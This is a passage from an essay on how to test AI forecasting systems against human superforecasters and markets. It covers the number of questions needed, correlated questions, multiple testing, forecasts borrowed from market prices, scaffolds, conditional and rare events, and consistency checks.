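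Rankings in the Cup also depend on who else takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of a Metaculus bot that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%. Most of the 1,130 participants answered few questions, though, and the bot was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose $g$ is the real average gap between two forecasters and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap from question to question. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly

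$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

independent questions. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 implies that $s$ was about 42 points, so about 35 questions would have been enough to detect a gap of 20. In spring 2026, $s$ was only about 18 points, but a gap of 1.25 would still take about 1,650 questions. With 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is more than five years. The bots would have changed completely by then. If the real gap is 0.26, the tester would need at least 38,000 questions.

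These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but a single event, such as a war, can affect many of them. Suppose the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, which sounds negligible. Then 99 questions are worth

$$\frac{99}{1+98\times 0.05} \approx 17$$

independent ones. FutureEval gives less weight to some related questions in the bots' contest, but it counts all the professionals' questions equally.

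Another problem is that if enough AI systems are tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. A superforecaster made this point in a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the statistical point is right. Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market price. Without a correction for the number of tests, the two best results, from Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017), looked significant. After correction, no entry significantly beat the price.

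Dominus argues that these two results should count without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the point of comparison from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, whose system the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

### Which questions, and how hard

A forecaster's score also depends on which questions the tester asks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for including whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record among its market questions, which should require judgement about unusual events. A system with quick access to temperature data has an advantage on that question. Good Judgment would prefer questions from people who have decisions to make.

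Many questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Everyone who follows the news should give almost the same answer to these questions, so most of the information about who forecasts better comes from the other half.

Early results leave out questions that take years to settle. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 were still open two years later. The current scores therefore reflect little of any difference between people and AI systems on long-range questions.

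### Borrowed forecasts

ForecastBench shows each forecaster a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. According to Dominus, a forecaster who simply repeated that price on every question would have an index of about 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Their apparent skill on these questions therefore came almost entirely from the market, and they would have scored higher by copying the price exactly.

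The best systems may be doing something similar. *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. But a high correlation doesn't prove copying, since Jeffreys's law implies that two good forecasters working separately should also agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one wrote that the market's 36% looked about right.

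It's more informative to measure how much a forecaster's predictions add to the market's, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only the results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters suggested an improvement.

*Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one decision is weak evidence. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 100% instead of 92% gains 0.08 nats if the cut happens, but the penalty is infinite if it doesn't.

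A forecast copied from a market price can be as good as any other for someone who only wants to know the chance of a cut. But it is little evidence that whoever copied it has an accurate model of the economy, though the traders who set the price may have one.

### The model and its tools

A similar problem arises when a developer builds a forecasting system around a language model. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. When the system forecasts well, its accuracy is partly due to the search engine, the journalists whose articles it finds and the people who designed the steps.

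Developers call the programs around a model a *scaffold*. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best bots with scaffolds in autumn 2025 beat their counterpart without one by 5 to 11 points per question. It estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. It also cites a live test in which removing web search made the Brier loss 3.6 times as large.

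Even the plain bots that Metaculus runs get a summary of the news and a short set of instructions, one of which is to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model might not have done this unprompted. Using the same instructions for every model makes the comparison between models fairer, but each score still reflects the model and its instructions together.

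Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that will use the whole system should test all of it. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned in training should test it without the search engine, but then the model has to forecast without recent news, which no human forecaster would do.

### Conditional, distant and rare events

Most of these records concern questions about what will happen, but people making decisions often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but they had no up-to-date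 measurement.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. In Alexander's example, the economy may be more likely to do badly if the Democrats win an election, but only because a bad economy helps them win. The same problem arose with Erin and Frank's barometer. A forecaster can try to correct for such shared causes by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which an AI can do much more easily than a team of people. The correction works only if the forecaster thinks of the right circumstances.

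The Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to see what the decision does, which nobody can do with a national election. Alexander suggests that a system's relative skill at ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in the game and in the real world, though nobody has shown this.

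Long-range forecasts are harder to check because the tester has to wait. *Superforecasting* reports that the accuracy of Tetlock's original experts fell towards chance when they forecast events about five years away. No comparable record exists for current AI systems, because none of them has existed for five years.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes a great many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different disasters a 1% chance each, and the real chance of each is 3%. If the disasters are independent, there is a 42% chance that two or fewer will happen, in which case a tester would see nothing wrong. The Brier score wouldn't help much either, because the mistake adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss, about one fiftieth of the margin by which Cassi's system beat the market price. The mistake might still matter a great deal to someone who bought too little insurance because of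 these forecasts.

### Checks that need no outcomes

A tester can learn something about such forecasts before the outcomes are known by checking whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall by June and a 20% chance that it will fall by December. A gambler can sell the forecaster a ticket for 30p that pays £1 if the government falls by June, and buy one from the forecaster for 20p that pays £1 if it falls by December. The gambler gains 10p if the government falls by June, because the two payouts cancel out, or if it has not fallen by December, because neither ticket pays. If it falls between July and December, the gambler gains £1.10.

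The same idea applies to conditional forecasts. If $B$ is a Democratic victory and $A$ is a stock market crash, the probabilities must satisfy

$$P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid \text{not }B).$$

A forecaster who gives $B$ a 50% chance, and gives a crash a 20% chance if $B$ happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, must give a crash a 15% chance overall. An answer of 25% would contradict the other forecasts. A tester could use this check to find a system that has misunderstood what a conditional question means, without waiting for an election.

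In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that language models that made more logically consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters have become more consistent but still sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the sealed box are each consistent, but at least one of the two people is wrong. A developer can also add a program that adjusts a system's probabilities until they are consistent, without giving the system any new information about the world.

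### Does broad success mean a good model?

The best argument that forecasting well shows an accurate model of the world is the variety of the questions. FutureEval's have covered petrol prices, Tesla's deliveries, global temperatures and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares. A system that relied on one useful method, such as betting on the status quo, should fall behind professionals who also use that method and know more. It's hard to see how a bot team could match them on so many subjects without a lot of accurate information about how the world works, or the ability to find and use it. Systems that forecast the news also face unexpected events all the time, whereas the faults in the Manhattan taxi networks appeared when researchers forced detours.

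However, a system may match professional forecasters by having more information rather than a better understanding. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is speed, which lets it look up past frequencies for almost every part of a question. One company's bot also gathered information that few human forecasters would, by reading election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

Past frequencies also work best when the future resembles the past. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single surprise proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, and some experts doubt that anything is wrong with the forecasts. But if the errors stay in the same direction,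 a tester can detect them by scoring the questions about AI separately, as Dawid's tester does by selecting particular days.
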